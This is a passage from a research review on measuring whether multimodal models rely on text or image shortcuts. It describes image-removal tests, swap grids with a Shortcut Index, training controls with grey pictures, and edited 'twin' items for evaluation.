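| InternVL3.5-8B | 25.4 | 6.9 | 18.5 points |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 20.2 | 4.1 | 16.1 points |

Singla and colleagues call this difference the image's contribution. It ranges from 16 to 45 points, and almost all of that variation comes from accuracy with the image. The contribution is small for Phi-4 because the model answers fewer questions correctly with the image, so it is not evidence that Phi-4 relies on text more than Qwen does.

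The researchers conclude that the questions can't be answered from text alone, and for these six models that is nearly true. (They didn't run the proprietary models without images, partly because of the cost.) But a model may still rely on text when it has the image. Phi-4 gets about 80% of the questions wrong with the image, and some of those wrong answers may be the ones the text suggests. A test that removes the image and counts only correct answers doesn't detect this. Checking how often a model gives the same wrong answer with and without the image would be more informative.

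On multiple-choice tests, guessing also makes the image look less important than it is. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting chance accuracy before comparing scores. Without the images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B kept 83% of its accuracy on the BLINK benchmark and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. After the correction, it kept 27% and 66%.

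A missing image is also an unusual input, and a model can learn to handle it without getting better at using images. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a mix of real images and blank ones labelled as blank. They measured how often the model answered as if the picture supported the question when it didn't.

| Model | Blank picture | Wrong picture, same subject area | Wrong picture, different subject area |
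|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72% | 37% | 25% |
| After training with real and blank pictures | 0% | 92% | 92% |

The trained model looks perfect when judged only on blank pictures. It does much worse with a wrong picture than it did before training. The AI judge that produced these figures tended to overcount such answers, but the contrast is far too large for overcounting to explain.

### Swapping inputs and setting them in conflict

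Replacing the image with another real image avoids the problem of blank inputs. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, used swaps to test models that take both images and sound. They looked for a shortcut in which the model uses the picture to answer a question about the sound, for example by reporting a cello sound because a cello is visible.

They start with two real clips that have different answers to the same question, such as "Is there a cello sound?" Combining each clip's image with each clip's sound gives four versions. For each version, they measure the model's margin, which is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Here is an invented example:

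| | Sound with a cello | Sound without a cello |
|---|---|---|
| Image from the cello clip | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Image from the other clip | 0.6 | −1.4 |

Changing the sound moves the margin by 1.6 with the first image and by 2.0 with the second, so the average sound effect is 1.8. Changing the image moves it by 1.4 or 1.8, depending on the sound, so the average image effect is 1.6. The image effect's share of the total is 1.6/3.4, or 0.47. Ma and Lin call this share the Shortcut Index, and it should be zero for a question about sound.

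Both inputs need to vary because a single swap measures the effect of the image with only one of the sounds. In the example, swapping only the image of the cello clip gives 1.4 but doesn't show that the effect is larger with the other sound.

On 65 questions about sound in music videos, Qwen2.5-Omni had average effects of 1.64 for sound and 1.68 for the image, and an average index of 0.48. MiniCPM-o-2.6, from another model family, had an index of 0.55. The index isn't automatically close to one half, since on questions about the picture, Qwen2.5-Omni had an image effect of 5.01 and a sound effect of 1.57.

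Ma and Lin then trained another version of Qwen2.5-Omni on such grids, with labels that followed the sound for questions about sound and the image for questions about the image. On 128 new questions about sound, its index fell from 0.56 to 0.22. Among the answers it wrote out when the image and sound disagreed, the share that followed the sound rose by 13.7 points. Training with one input missing worked much less well than training on the full grids, leaving the index about 0.2 higher and the share of answers that followed the sound 18 points lower. Training with missing inputs thus prepares a model poorly for conflicting ones, which is another reason not to treat a removal test and a conflict test as interchangeable.

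Clips with mismatched sound and picture have their own drawback, which is that they penalise reasonable use of the picture along with careless use. In ordinary videos, a visible cello is good evidence of a cello sound, and a person listening to a faint recording might reasonably rely on it.

An average can also hide effects on individual questions. In the trained model, the image effect averaged about 0.07, close to zero. But when Ma and Lin averaged the size of the effect and ignored its direction, they got 0.34. The image still pushed some answers towards "yes" and others towards "no", and these effects mostly cancelled out.

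### Training with and without the shortcut

Changing the test input shows what input a trained model uses, but not whether it learned to use it from the images in its training data. To test this, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and varied the training input that came with each problem. The table gives the accuracy gain in percentage points, averaged over three training runs.

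| Given during training | Gain when tested with images | Gain when tested without images |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 23.8 | 3.6 |
| Captions instead of images | 17.1 | 3.7 |
| Nothing | 13.7 | 4.4 |
| Plain grey pictures | 12.5 | 3.2 |

Training with grey pictures gave more than half the gain of training with real ones, and 78% of it for a model with 7 billion parameters. Yet most of the gain disappeared when the researchers removed the test images. A removal test would show that the improved model needs the image, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model had learned to use images better by seeing them in training.

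This affects how to interpret another result from Singla and colleagues. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning, and its accuracy on questions from new sources rose from 40.9% to as much as 58.4%. They take the improvement as evidence of less reliance on text. A control run with grey pictures would show how much of the improvement depended on the images.

Ye and colleagues next built training data in which the question alone reveals almost nothing about the answer. Each picture is a plot of labelled points, and a typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. Each plot is paired with a copy that has one change. In one pair, the lowest point moves from (−1, −1) to (6, −1), so the answer changes from −1 to 6 while the question stays the same. In other pairs, the picture changes but the answer doesn't.

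A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on plots with 8 or 12 points and tested on plots with 20. Its accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps and to 87.5% after 100. Replacing the test images with grey ones reduced accuracy to zero. Training on grey images for 30 steps produced essentially none of the gain, but this control is less informative than it looks because the model almost never answered correctly during that training and so had few rewards to learn from.

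A third version of the model is a better comparison because it trained on the same pictures, but with a caption from which it could often read the answer. By the end of training, it answered 97–99% of the training questions correctly, about as many as the model trained without captions. But when tested with pictures alone, it had gained only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for the model trained without captions. The main difference between the two was the text shortcut, so this is strong evidence that the shortcut reduced what the model learned about using the picture.

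Part of the shortfall may come from testing the model without the captions it was trained with. With captions, it reached at most 65.5%, still below the roughly 75% of the model trained on pictures alone. But the captions for 20-point plots were poor and may have misled the caption-trained model. The untrained model could answer only 13% of the questions from them. Controlled training also requires access to the training process. It tests a training method, so it can't show whether an existing model relies on text.

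Editing a picture can introduce new cues. To check for these, Ye and colleagues trained four simple classifiers to tell twins apart using features such as file size and general image statistics. The classifiers failed on the 20-point test set, but the researchers note that other classifiers might still find cues.

Twins also allow stricter scoring, where a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that ignores the image and always gives its most probable answer scores zero on twins with different answers. In two longer runs, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on geometry problems rose from 17.5% to about 44%, while its score on a separate set of twins, which test finding and reading points in a picture, fell from 45.5% to 41%.

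### Choosing which items to edit

The split can make these tests more efficient by showing which items to edit. In the shortcut-success subset, the text pattern and the picture usually point to the same answer, so a correct answer is little evidence of which one the model used. Changing the picture to make the other answer correct makes them conflict. Srikanth and Rudinger chose their items on the same principle.

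Such edits also supply the measurement that the copying model lacked. With L for the copying share and c₁ for the full model's own accuracy on the shortcut-success subset, its overall accuracy there was:

s = L + (1 − L)c₁

If the pictures change so that the other answer is right in every pair, the probe's choices stay the same and are now all wrong. The full model can be right only where it judges for itself:

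s′ = (1 − L)c₁

L = s − s′

The drop in accuracy therefore equals the copying share, provided the edited pairs are as easy to judge from the picture as the originals. In the example of 400 pairs, any copying share from 0 to 55% fitted the results. The edits would separate these cases:

| Copying share L | Accuracy before the edit | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 85% |
| 20% | 85% | 65% |
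| 40% | 85% | 45% |
| 55% | 85% | 30% |

Editing a random 100 of the 240 pairs would be enough to distinguish most of these, since the standard error of the accuracy after the edit is at most 5 points. The edits themselves might make the pictures harder to judge. To control for that, one could edit other pictures from the same subset without changing the right answer, as in some of Ye and colleagues' twins, and use the accuracy on those in place of s.

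The same reasoning gives an upper limit for the edited SNLI items. RoBERTa's accuracy was 73% after the edits and at most 100% before them, so it copied on at most 27% of the items. This limit applies to items with usable clues, and copying is probably rarer in the dataset as a whole.

The shortcut-fail subset needs a different edit, one that keeps the picture and removes the suspected cue from the wording. In the 400-pair example, both models get 88 pairs wrong, and the text pattern may already conflict with the picture. If the full model picks the right answer after the edit, the cue probably caused the error. If it is still wrong, the pair may be hard or mislabeled. It is best to change one feature at a time, which the POVID case study did not do.

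For a cue that people can identify, such as extra scenery, the two kinds of edit can be combined in a grid like Ma and Lin's. The duck pair would have four versions, with the woman feeding ducks or reading, and the extra scenery in answer A or answer B. The four differences in score would give a picture effect and a scenery effect for that pair.

The results for each pair are worth keeping along with the average. If the full model has learned the same patterns as the probe, it should keep its old answer most often on the pairs where the probe's two scores were furthest apart. If its failures to switch are unrelated to the probe's scores, the cause is more likely to be something else, such as edits that are hard to see.
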